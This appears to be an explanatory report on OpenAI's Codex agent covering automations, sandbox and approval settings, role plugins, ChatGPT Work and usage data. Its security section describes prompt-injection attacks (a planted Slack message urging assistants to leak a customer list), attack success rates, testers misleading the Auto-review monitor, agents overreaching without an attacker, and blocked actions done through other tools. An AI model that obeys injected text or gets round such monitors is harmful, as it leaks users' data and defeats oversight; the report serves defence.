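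Aident's *Codex Scheduled Tasks Running at Wrong Times* describes an August GitHub report from a Windows user who had scheduled a task for weekday times including 13:00 and 14:30. At about 13:22, the app showed the next run as 40 minutes away, which matched neither time, and the task later ran outside its schedule. Aident notes that one report doesn't show that every automation has this fault.

These reports don't show how often automations fail, because people rarely post on a forum when one works. Two of them also predate the April release. But the reports do show that users need a way to notice a run that never finished, particularly if they have asked Codex to stay silent when it has nothing to report.

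OpenAI claimed in April that Codex could wake up and continue a long-term task, "potentially across days or weeks". This is believable for work done in short, repeated runs. Missing one of Maria's 48 checks delays her by ten minutes, and the next check may well succeed. The manager's review could continue for months if the computer is on each Friday and someone reads the results.

The claim is much less convincing for a long project in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose Codex schedules only one step at a time and, for illustration, that 99% of wake-ups succeed. The chance of completing 20 steps without a failure is then about 82% (0.99^20). A single failure could end the work, because Codex would never schedule the next step. A fixed daily wake-up is safer because it gives Codex another chance to notice that the work has stalled. OpenAI's announcement gave no completion rates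 and no example of a thread that had worked for weeks.

OpenAI has continued to develop agents that run for longer. In August, Wired reported that the company was testing a mode in which Codex would keep creating follow-up tasks for itself until the user put it "to sleep" (Slashdot, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that look for useful work in a person's connected apps. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026).

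## Permissions, and the risks of connected and unattended agents

Several layers of settings control what Codex may do, from the sandbox on the user's computer to the rules a company sets for its employees. They matter most when Codex can reach a mailbox or a customer database, or runs while its user is away.

### Sandbox modes and approval policies

OpenAI offers three sandbox modes:

- In `read-only`, Codex can look at files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
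- In `workspace-write`, Codex can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. Commands have no network access unless the user turns it on.
- In `danger-full-access`, commands run without a sandbox, so nothing limits which files they change or which networks they use.

Even in `workspace-write`, a few folders inside the project stay read-only. One is `.codex`, which can hold Codex's settings, so the agent can't loosen its limits by editing those settings.

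The approval policy determines what happens when Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox. With `on-request`, Codex asks the user. With `never`, it doesn't ask, so any action the sandbox blocks fails. This makes `never` restrictive in `read-only` mode but risky with full access, where nothing blocks an action and nobody sees it first. Under a stricter policy, `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command that isn't known to be safe.

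OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control and `read-only` for other folders, presumably because a bad edit is harder to undo without a change history.

The ChatGPT desktop app now offers three combinations under simpler names, according to OpenAI's *权限* (Permissions). "Ask for approval" is `workspace-write` with `on-request`. "Auto-review" keeps the same sandbox but sends approval requests to a second AI agent. "Full access" removes the sandbox and the prompts. Users must enable the last two in the app's settings before selecting them.

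### One Slack post, layer by layer

Suppose an employee at the invented company asks Codex to post the weekly customer report in #support. The company has replaced the plugin's Slack app integration with its own MCP server, because Codex lets users set approvals separately for each tool on a plugin's server.

The sandbox doesn't stop the post, because it covers only commands and this request goes to the Slack server.

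The approval policy may stop Codex from posting. Codex can ask before using a tool whose label indicates side effects, and it requires approval for tools labelled destructive. But the server's developer writes those labels. If the developer wrongly labels the posting tool as read-only, Codex may post without asking.

The employee can avoid depending on the labels by adding per-tool settings to Codex's configuration file:

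```toml
[plugins."customer-problems".mcp_servers.slack]
enabled_tools = ["read_channel", "post_message"]
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"

[plugins."customer-problems".mcp_servers.slack.tools.read_channel]
approval_mode = "approve"
```

With these settings, Codex can read a channel freely but has to ask before it posts. It can't use any other tool on the server, such as one that deletes messages.

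Slack then applies its own permissions. If the connection allows only reading, the post fails even though the employee approved it. Where Codex can post also depends on whose account the server uses. If each employee signs in, Codex can post only where that employee can. If the company gave the server one shared account, Codex may be able to post in channels the employee can't open.

Administrators can restrict all of this in advance with a `requirements.toml` file. They can ban `never` and full access, or limit employees to an approved list of MCP servers. If an employee chooses a forbidden setting, Codex switches to an allowed one and notifies them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

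Administrators of Enterprise workspaces can let app integrations read but not write. They can also restrict the contents of a request. One example in OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) is an email tool that can send only to addresses at the company's own domain. A similar rule could limit Slack posts to #support.

ChatGPT has its own approval settings for connected apps, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending a message as an example of an action that may need more review. Companies need to check both products, because restrictions on custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly apply to Codex in the terminal or a code editor.

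### Automations run without asking

Automations use the `never` approval policy wherever the organization allows it, so they rely on the sandbox instead of approval prompts to limit what Codex does. Restricting the sandbox can make a task fail, but loosening it lets Codex take more actions that nobody checks.

Maria's pull request check, for example, would fail in `workspace-write` because GitHub's command-line tool needs the network. Full access would fix that, but it would also let Codex delete files or upload code while she is in a meeting.

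OpenAI recommends keeping `workspace-write` and adding rules that let chosen commands run outside the sandbox. Maria could allow commands that begin with `gh pr view` or `gh pr checks`, which only read from GitHub. A rule that allowed every command beginning with `gh` would also let Codex merge the pull request.

The outcome of an automated Slack post is harder to predict. OpenAI explains which commands and file changes fail in each sandbox mode, but not how the `never` approval setting affects an app action that would normally need approval. It is safer to test such an automation in a private channel before scheduling it.

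ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can pause for approval. A Friday review may then arrive late, but the manager can refuse anything before ChatGPT sends it.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, somebody writes text so that an AI agent will treat it as an instruction. The text may be in an email, a support ticket or a web page. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

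Someone could post a message in the #support Slack channel telling AI assistants to send the customer list to an outside address. If Codex can only read Slack and write a page, the worst likely result is a bad report. If it can also open the customer database and send email, the same message could lead it to leak the list. Plugins can therefore add risk both by bringing in text from strangers and by giving Codex more ways to act on it.

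Event-triggered tasks add another risk, because anyone who knows the user's address can start a Gmail-triggered task by sending a message, which ChatGPT then reads. Filtering by sender reduces this risk. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* notes that Enterprise administrators must enable event triggers before employees can use them.

Attacks of this kind are rare on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Most of the hidden text addressed to AI was harmless, and two thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. The count leaves out attacks in visible text, so the true number is probably higher.

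More than half of the 43 attacks targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run tests. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments.

Determined attackers do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which participants succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of about 12,000 (about 60 attacks) against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks worked less often in coding scenarios, perhaps because those more closely resembled the models' safety training. If so, agents may be easier to mislead when they handle email than when they handle code, which would make office plugins riskier.

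*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories with a malicious file, and Codex did poorly. When the user asked for a test run, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 45.0% with GPT-5.5, compared with 12.5% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 11.8% on OpenCode, another coding agent, with GPT-5.4.

Codex and OpenCode used the same model in two of these tests, so the gap must come from something else, such as the harness or its settings. Codex raised an alert in only 10.3% of GPT-5.4 runs and 2.5% of GPT-5.5 runs. Each rate seems to be based on about 40 runs, and OpenAI has released newer models since. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and users shouldn't count on Codex to warn them about a repository they don't trust.

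Training can make a model more resistant to attacks. *SecPO* (2026) reports a method that cut attack success on Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. In one set of tests, 140 attacks still succeeded. In 75 of those, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only that the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

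OpenAI also trains its models to resist injections, but its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* acknowledges that its safeguards don't eliminate the risk. It is safer to assume that an injection will sometimes work and to limit what it can do. The weekly report needs only read access to Slack and Jira, so the company could leave out the posting tool and have the employee paste the report into the channel.

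By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of opening live pages, which reduces its exposure to newly planted text. Once a user turns on network access for commands, those commands have unrestricted access unless the separate `network_proxy` setting limits them to approved domains. Data can still leak through an approved site that accepts uploads, such as GitHub.

### Auto-review

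Approval prompts protect only users who read and understand them. An account manager can judge whether a message should go to #support, but may not know what a long terminal command does. Programmers also get careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets Codex run almost any program it writes.

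OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026, about a week after the big update. When Codex asks to do something that needs approval, a second agent decides instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the proposed action and a condensed record of the conversation and tool results, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If it refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, Codex stops the turn.

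Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In manual approval mode, all 720 actions would have interrupted the user.

A reviewer that approves 99% of requests might just be lenient, so its record on harmful actions matters more. In tests on artificial cases, it refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. It also refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far with no attacker involved.

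These are good results for a filter, but an attacker can keep trying. If 100 injections fool the main agent and each has an independent 0.7% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one gets through is about 50% (1 − 0.993^100). Attackers can also adapt to the reviewer, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Auto-review also checks only actions that need approval, so it won't catch Codex deleting the wrong file inside the project folder. It doesn't protect automations that run under the `never` policy either, because there is nothing for it to review. If a company bans `never`, automations use the approval behaviour of the user's selected mode, which should restore auto-review for users who have turned it on.

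OpenAI combines Auto-review with firmer limits for its own staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setup that forbids full access and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

### Harmful skills, hooks and servers

A supply-chain attack comes through something the user chose to install. A skill may be malicious from the start, or a useful MCP server may become harmful after an update. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on the user's task, so the skill's author can present a harmful step as part of that task. For example, the skill's instructions can describe searching for passwords as setting up a login.

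Estimates of how many skills are malicious depend on what researchers count. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) judged 338 skill listings, 5.4% of those it examined, to be malicious or suspicious. The largest group of these was hacking tools openly published as such, which security testers may have good reason to use. The paper notes a similar rate, about one in 20, in an earlier set of 31,132 skills that *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected from two marketplaces in December 2025.

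Studies that looked for confirmed or hidden attacks found far fewer:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, or 0.16%. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the activity.
- *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in a set of about 150,000. Reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, or 0.27%.
- *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid an attack behind a legitimate function, or 0.06%. People checked only a sample of the flagged skills, so there may have been more.

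The rates of well under 1% are the better guide for someone worried about installing a disguised attack, although scanners miss some attacks. These rates come from open marketplaces, where publishing is easy, and none of these studies gives a rate for OpenAI's plugin directory. Codex users probably face more risk installing from a link or an unfamiliar repository than from the directory.

### Curation, hook trust and allowlists

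OpenAI checks plugins before it lists them, but marketplace checks have a mixed record. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security protections. Marketplaces removed all 157 skills reported by *Do Not Mention This to the User*, but removal can come too late for people who have already installed one. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that popularity didn't screen out threats either.

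Some plugins in OpenAI's directory have an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means that OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI tells companies that the badge doesn't replace their own security review.

Codex checks hooks separately. When the user approves a plugin's hook, Codex stores a fingerprint of the exact definition approved. If an update changes the definition, Codex skips the hook until the user approves it again, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*.

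A hook definition often just names a script to run. Datadog Security Labs found that the review covers the definition but not the contents of the files it refers to, so someone could change the script without changing the approved definition. Administrators can avoid this by allowing only hooks that the company manages itself.

Companies can also use hooks defensively, for example to block certain commands before they run. OpenAI calls this a guardrail rather than a complete barrier, because Codex can often carry out a blocked action with another tool.

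An allowlist of MCP servers stops employees from adding unknown ones. Codex enables a server only if its name and its command or web address match an approved entry. This check doesn't cover what the server does, so an approved remote server still passes if its developer later adds a harmful tool.

A marketplace entry for a plugin stored in Git can specify an exact commit, so later changes don't reach employees until somebody updates the entry. If the entry follows a branch instead, changes can reach employees without that update. For plugins from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, OpenAI also accepts a range of versions, which can let in a new release that nobody at the company has reviewed.

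On Business and Enterprise plans, Codex can fetch administrators' rules from OpenAI's servers when the user signs in, and it keeps a copy on the computer. If it has no valid copy and can't reach the server, it starts without those rules. A company that depends on them should also install the rules file on each computer, where Codex can read it without a connection.

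## Plugins for sales, finance, data analysis and other office roles

The fullest example of office work in the April announcement is a single sentence in which Codex finds the open comments in Google Docs that need the user's attention, gathers context from Slack, Notion and the codebase, and returns a prioritized list of actions. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced plugins for whole jobs, such as sales or investment banking, and in July it moved most of this work into ChatGPT.

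### The Google Docs example, step by step

Suppose a product manager at the invented company is drafting an announcement about the order export fix. Colleagues have left three comments in the Google Doc:

1. From sales: "Is the fix live yet?"
2. From marketing: "Please use the new logo."
3. From finance: "Do we owe the affected customers a refund?"

OpenAI doesn't explain which component does each step, but most of it follows from how plugins work. Codex reads the document and its comments through the Google Drive plugin's app integration, and the model then decides which comments need the manager's attention. If the manager once mentioned that a colleague handles logos, Codex's memory feature can help it leave out the second comment.

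Codex searches Slack and Notion through their own app integrations. It doesn't need a plugin for the codebase if the manager's computer has a copy, because the command tool can read those files. The code might show that a developer merged the fix on Tuesday, while a Slack message gives Thursday as the release date. Codex would then need both facts to answer the first comment, since customers don't have the fix until the release.

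OpenAI's example gives no rules for the ranking. A team could write a skill that puts questions about money first. Without one, Codex may rank the release date first because it found the most material on that topic. The refund question matters more, but Slack and Notion may contain nothing on it because nobody has decided yet. The manager has to notice the gap and take the question to someone who can decide.

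### Six plugins for six kinds of job

On 2 June, OpenAI released six plugins, each for one kind of job. According to OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), they together include 62 apps and 110 skills and require no coding.

| Plugin | Examples of its work | Some of the connected services |
|---|---|---|
| Data analytics | Explaining why a figure changed, building dashboards | Snowflake, Databricks Genie, Hex, Tableau |
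| Creative production | Turning a brief into campaign boards and versions of an ad | Figma, Canva, Shutterstock |
| Sales | Preparing for meetings, updating customer records, finding deals at risk | Salesforce, HubSpot, Slack |
| Product design | Making a working prototype from a live web page or screenshots | Figma, Canva |
| Public equity investing | Reviewing company earnings, testing the case for buying a share | FactSet, LSEG, Moody's |
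| Investment banking | Preparing pitches, comparing companies and past deals | FactSet, PitchBook, Moody's |

The two finance plugins rely on much the same information. OpenAI's *Investment Banking* lists 12 apps and 23 skills, and OpenAI's *Public Equity Investing* lists 15 apps and 23 skills. Each page names only eight of its apps, and seven of those appear on both pages.

The skills differ more, judging by their names. Bankers get one for listing possible buyers of a company, and investors get one for keeping a calendar of events that could move a share price.

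Both plugins have a skill for building a discounted cash flow model, which estimates what a company is worth from the cash it should generate in future. The simplest version assumes that the cash grows at a steady rate forever:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors want for waiting and taking the risk. Suppose a company will generate $10 million in cash next year and the discount rate is 9%. If the cash grows by 3% a year, the company is worth about $167 million ($10 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03)). At 4% growth, it is worth $200 million. One percentage point of growth raises the valuation by a fifth, so Codex can get every formula right and still produce a misleading valuation, and the banker has to be able to defend the growth rate.

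Two other features from the same day could help with this kind of review. With annotations, the user can highlight a claim in a document and ask Codex where it came from, though someone still has to open the source. With Sites, Codex builds an interactive web page that colleagues can open from a link. A banker could ask for a page where clients change the growth rate and see how the valuation changes. The banker would not have to look at the code Codex writes for it, which is convenient but means a mistake in the calculation could go unnoticed.

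The data analytics plugin has a skill that sends each request to the right procedure. In the copy on skills.sh, a request has to depend on data to start an analysis, even if it contains words such as "report" or "dashboard". The skill also covers disputes over definitions. For example, the sales team might count signed contracts as revenue while the finance team counts payments received. If someone asks Codex which figure belongs in an email to the chief executive, it should first check whether the two are comparable and which definition ought to apply. Codex can explain the difference, but the company has to choose which definition to use.

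### From a request to a customer proposal

OpenAI Academy's *How sales teams use Codex* (2026), the guide to a June webinar, follows the Sales plugin from a one-line request to a proposal, using made-up data that includes a customer called Harborline. The seller begins by typing "Use the Sales plugin to prep me for my upcoming customer meetings."

Kortix's *Prepare For Meeting*, a third-party copy of the plugin's skill for this task, contains the procedure. For a single meeting, it runs roughly as follows:

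1. Codex loads the seller's saved preferences and checks which services it can use.
2. It looks for the meeting in the calendar. If the request is too vague, it makes at most three tool calls before asking the seller to choose from up to five meetings.
3. It looks up the customer in the company's CRM (customer relationship management) system, the database of customers and deals.
4. It searches notes from earlier calls, then email, internal messages and documents, for promises and unanswered questions.
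5. It searches the public web if that would improve the brief.
6. It writes the brief under fixed headings: summary, goal, open questions, proposed agenda and background. The background includes links to its sources where possible.

The skill names kinds of sources, such as "calendar" and "crm", and leaves Codex to match them to the company's own products. A company that uses HubSpot can therefore follow the same procedure as one that uses Salesforce. This helps explain why OpenAI now lists 41 apps for the Sales plugin but only 18 skills. Three of the apps, Granola, Fireflies and Otter.ai, take notes in meetings, and most sellers would need only one.

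Much of the skill is about which sources Codex should trust. Codex should take the state of a deal from the CRM, even if a Slack message or news article seems to answer the question. If it can't open the CRM, it should say so in the brief. These rules are sensible but depend on people keeping good records. If the seller agreed to a discount by phone and never wrote it down, Codex can't find it, and the brief may lead a colleague to quote the wrong price.

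In the webinar, the Harborline brief recommends an AI workshop at the customer's office. The seller asks Codex to write a proposal for it, using a template in the same folder. OpenAI Academy advises checking the proposal's customer details, objective, agenda, working group, expected output and next steps, and whether it sounds right for that customer. Codex then drafts an email to the main contacts at Harborline, and the seller edits and sends it.

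The brief needs the closest check because the proposal and the email both build on it. If Harborline's real concern is price, even a well-written workshop proposal is the wrong document. The seller may know about that concern from talking to the customer, but Codex may not.

The skill also has Codex end nearly every reply by offering a next step. One offer is an automation that checks the calendar at 9:00 each weekday and prepares a brief for one important meeting. Codex may ask in the same message whether a revised brief needs more changes. If the seller answers "okay looks good", the skill has Codex treat that as permission to create the automation, though a busy seller could easily mean only that the brief is fine. Codex must report what it has set up, so the seller has a chance to cancel it.

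### How this differs from an April plugin

Atlassian Rovo, from the April release, connects only to Atlassian's products. Before the Harborline meeting, the seller could use it to check whether developers had fixed a fault the customer reported, but not to read the seller's calendar, the CRM system or the notes from the last call. For those, the seller would need several more plugins and would have to explain to Codex how to combine them. OpenAI has already done that work in the Sales plugin.

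Some plugins for a single service also come with plenty of instructions. According to OpenAI's listing, the Salesforce plugin has one app and 60 skills, including ones for managing approvals and planning how to handle an account. It can draft a price quote from the company's product list and flag anything the seller should confirm. A sales team that keeps nearly everything in Salesforce might not need the broader Sales plugin, which is more useful when records are spread across several services.

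### ChatGPT Work and the merger

On 9 July, five weeks after the role plugins came out, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent inside ChatGPT that uses Codex's technology to collect information from connected apps and turn it into documents, spreadsheets, slides or Sites. The same day, Codex users received the merged ChatGPT desktop app as an ordinary update, and OpenAI renamed its previous desktop app ChatGPT Classic. Work and Codex share one plugin directory.

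By autumn, OpenAI was dividing the product into three parts. Chat answers quick questions, Work handles longer tasks and finished documents, and Codex is for software development and technical work. On the web and on phones, Work runs on OpenAI's servers. In the desktop app it can also run on the user's computer and, with permission, use local files.

The seller could start the Harborline brief in Work on a phone and finish it on a laptop. The brief wouldn't appear in Codex, which keeps a separate history.

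Companies can block Work's cloud tasks and still allow Work to run on employees' computers. Even then, OpenAI may store messages and other context from local tasks in the cloud.

Work and Codex draw on the same usage allowance. OpenAI's examples of what it covers are based on coding tasks, so a sales manager can't easily tell from them how many meeting briefs a subscription covers.

The merger changed what the name Codex refers to. In June, OpenAI was promoting Codex to bankers and marketers. OpenAI's *How sales teams use ChatGPT Work* (2026), published on 14 July, sends readers to the same Harborline webinar, with a note that the webinar's workflows had "lived in the former Codex app". Codex can still use plugins, but OpenAI now directs office workers to Work. If someone starts an analysis in Chat on the web, the data analytics plugin's skill, as copied on skills.sh, also instructs ChatGPT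 to recommend switching to Work before it looks at any data.

### The Admin plugin

On 25 August, OpenAI released a plugin for people who manage a company's ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) describes how an administrator can ask about usage, make a change and confirm the result in one conversation.

For example, the administrator at the invented company could ask which teams are close to their credit limit, learn that the sales team will run out before the end of the month, and raise that team's limit. The plugin can also add and remove members, work out why someone can't use a feature, and approve or deny requests for more spending. It can do only what the administrator is allowed to do.

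Changing a team's limit on credits is not coding, but it is easier to check than a sales brief because the plugin reports whether the limit changed. Deciding whether the sales team should have more credits is harder.

Companies can automate some of these decisions by granting access whenever a request meets set criteria and sending other requests to a person. A rule based on the employee's department is fairly safe, but letting the model judge whether the employee's written reason is convincing would make the decision vulnerable to prompt injection.

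OpenAI reports that automated workflows resolved about 45% of its own IT support tickets and helped clear the backlog while the number of requests roughly doubled. Much of this comes from an agent that answers employees in Slack, so the figure doesn't measure the Admin plugin alone. If the workflows were new and the volume exactly doubled, people would have handled about 10% more tickets than before (2 × 0.55 = 1.1), rather than twice as many. OpenAI doesn't say how it decides that a ticket is resolved, or how many employees had to ask again.

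In August, OpenAI also released an Apple Messages plugin for both Codex and ChatGPT Work. It can search a person's text messages and send new ones from recent Macs.

### A general work agent, or Codex under another name?

OpenAI presents ChatGPT Work as an agent for every team in a company. It says its own sales staff used the agent to turn a first conversation with a customer into a tailored demonstration within 24 hours, instead of the usual weeks, and its finance staff used it to cut forecasting and the month-end close (checking and finalizing the month's accounts) from days to hours. A marketing manager at the automation software company Zapier credits it with finding seven figures in potential sales among neglected leads.

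The finance result is the most believable because account totals have to match and somebody notices when they don't, although a payment in the wrong category can be missed. The Zapier figure is weaker evidence, since potential sales may never become sales. None of the three examples includes an error rate or the time people spent correcting the output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* describes ChatGPT Work as mostly a rebranding of Codex for knowledge work. It says it is hard to tell what was new, since ChatGPT or Codex already had plugins, scheduled tasks and control of the user's computer. It compares the change to Anthropic's move from Claude Code to Cowork, a version of its agent for office tasks. Anthropic had released its own office plugins in February 2026. Shortly before OpenAI's launch, it extended Cowork to the web and phones, which The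 Decoder saw as a pre-emptive move.

The Decoder is right about the functions. OpenAI's sales page supports this by offering a webinar recorded for the old Codex app as a guide to Work, which would hardly be useful unless the procedures had stayed much the same. Most of the new material for office workers had arrived on 2 June, in the role plugins' skills.

Besides changing the name, the July release let people use the agent from a browser or a phone, without installing a desktop app or leaving a computer on. It also made the agent available inside ChatGPT, which many office workers already used and most would have tried before a product known for coding. For a salesperson who had never heard of Codex, this probably mattered more than any new function.

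It is also unclear how general the agent is. OpenAI wrote separate sets of skills for bankers and investors, even though both groups use much the same data. The model may need written procedures to do these jobs well, or it may already be capable enough and the skills mainly make its results consistent, like the fixed headings in a meeting brief. A company could test this by running the same ten tasks with and without the plugin and having an experienced colleague grade the results blind.

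OpenAI had already tried plugins in 2023. Co-founder Greg Brockman said that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready", according to The Decoder. If he is right, how well plugins work depends heavily on the model, and better models could make the same plugins more useful without any change to them.

### Dots and the return of the April example

By late 2026, OpenAI had also connected its plugins to dots, the always-on agents it launched in September. A dot can use the plugins to reach more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post.

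Dots need a lot of computing power, so OpenAI at first offered them only to subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and to Europe on 2 December. OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address, so that people can forward it conversations they want help with.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says dots are already on by default for Enterprise customers. But according to Ortiz, large companies can try them at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, and only then will OpenAI turn them on by default. Administrators who don't want an agent looking through connected apps should check their settings now.

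Like Codex in the Google Docs example, dots are meant to find useful work before the user asks. Ortiz, who had rarely found a helpful use for an agent, was won over by the notifications a dot sent without any instructions beyond the initial setup. That is one reporter's experience, but it suggests the approach can work outside a software team. A dot could find the finance colleague's comment overnight and draft a reply by morning, though the product manager would still have to find out whether the company owes anyone a refund.

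## Who uses Codex outside software development, and for what

In June 2026, about a fifth of Codex's 5 million weekly users used it mainly for work other than software development. Many of them still had it write code, for example to clean a dataset or build a small tool for their own job. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published far more about how much people use Codex than about what they gain from it.

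### How many people use Codex

Codex was growing quickly before the April release. It had 1.6 million users by 4 March (Kahn, 2026), and OpenAI announced 3 million weekly users around early April. On 21 April the company reported more than 4 million, in a post that Digital Applied (2026) quotes. Codex passed 5 million at the end of May, according to The Next Web (2026).

Later totals are much higher, but they combine Codex with ChatGPT Work. The two together had 10 million weekly users by 21 July, The Next Web reported. OpenAI reported more than 35 million at its developer conference on 29 September, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Since OpenAI now directs office workers to ChatGPT Work, many of the 35 million may never have opened Codex.

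OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2 June 2026) classifies about 20% of weekly Codex users as knowledge workers and more than 5% as personal users. In July, OpenAI wrote that more than 1 million people used Codex for work outside software development. This adds little to the June report, since 20% of 5 million weekly users is already 1 million.

OpenAI claimed in April that half of Codex's users gave it tasks other than coding. This is compatible with the 20%, since people who did so only occasionally would presumably count.

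### How the researchers classified users

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed Codex usage up to 11 June. Four of its six authors work at OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors for the company. The paper used automated classifiers to sort requests so that no researcher had to read users' messages.

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups: individual users on Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans; organizational users on Business or Enterprise plans; and OpenAI's own staff. The staff know the tools unusually well, receive training and have no usage limits. The researchers treat them as a possible preview of other workplaces, not as typical users.

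To separate developers from everyone else, a classifier gave each request one of three labels: developer, general knowledge worker or personal. Each user then received the label that appeared most often in their requests over the previous 30 days. If two labels tied, the most recent request determined the user's label.

A financial analyst who asks Codex for six Python scripts and four memos in a month counts as a developer, while a programmer who asks for four scripts and six memos counts as a knowledge worker. OpenAI's June report uses the same three groups and probably the same method, so its 20% describes what people ask for, not their jobs. That figure would leave out a shop owner who can't program and uses Codex mainly to build an app.

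The researchers checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier labelled more than 90% of the engineers as developers and more than 90% of the sales staff as knowledge workers. Data analysts and product managers would be a harder test, because they often do both kinds of work.

### Adoption in the three populations

| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
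|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex, out of everyone active on ChatGPT or Codex in 28 days | Fewer than 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the output tokens from both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Used at least one skill, out of the week's Codex users | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Never ran two tasks at once, out of the week's Codex users | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Fewer than one in 100 individual users used Codex, but it produced about a sixth of that group's output tokens (the tokens a model generates, including code and requests for tools). This is because an agent works through a task in many steps and its users tend to give it a lot to do.

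A few heavy users can therefore account for most of a total. Suppose nine lawyers use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while a tenth generates 9,000, all in Codex. Codex then accounts for half of the team's tokens, although its share of each lawyer's tokens averages only 10%.

Among legal staff at outside organizations, Codex produced 17.6% of all tokens but only 1.9% of the average user's tokens. For engineers, the figures were 88.3% and 26.8%. The average user's share is a better guide to how widely Codex has spread, and it suggests that Codex had barely reached legal departments by June. These figures cover only companies with good records of job titles.

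Some people also use Codex much like a chatbot. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. The other Codex turns can still be part of longer tasks, but Codex's token share probably includes a lot of ordinary conversation.

### Who the non-developers are

Johnston and colleagues also break the three labels into narrower ones. Adding these up gives about 26% knowledge workers among organizational Codex users and 30% among individual ones, both well above the 20% that OpenAI reported nine days before the data end. The figures may differ because they cover periods of different lengths, and a longer period brings in more occasional users, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

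Among Codex users in organizations, the largest group outside software development is product and project managers, at 7%. Many of them work alongside developers, so many of their requests probably concern software. Another 3% of users work in data analysis and business operations, about 1% in sales and customer success, and about 1% in finance and accounting. Legal and policy work accounts for 0.6%, as does recruiting.

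OpenAI released its plugins for sales and finance jobs on 2 June, too late for these figures to show much about whether they attracted anyone.

Students, teachers and academics are the largest group of individual users outside software development, at 7%. Personal uses, such as hobbies, household finances and entertainment, add about 8%.

### What people ask Codex to do

A second classifier sorted requests by the result the user wanted. The researchers calculated each person's mix of tasks over 28 days and then averaged across people, so that heavy users would not skew the results. For outside users, they used a 4% sample.

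Software tasks lead in all three populations. The most common categories are engineering operations (such as managing repositories and setting up servers), writing code, understanding existing code, checking code and managing applications. The populations differ in what they add to this:

- **Individual users** follow the general pattern, with software tasks at the top.
- **Organizational users** concentrate more on coding, especially writing code and asking how existing code works.
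- **OpenAI staff** do more research and engineering operations, and more work specific to departments such as sales and recruiting.

Johnston and colleagues' categories don't cleanly separate software work from office work. A salesperson's request that Codex update a customer record counts as managing applications, which they classify as software-related, while a programmer's request for a README counts as a "knowledge artifact", along with reports and memos. It is hard to tell which of these two kinds of error is larger.

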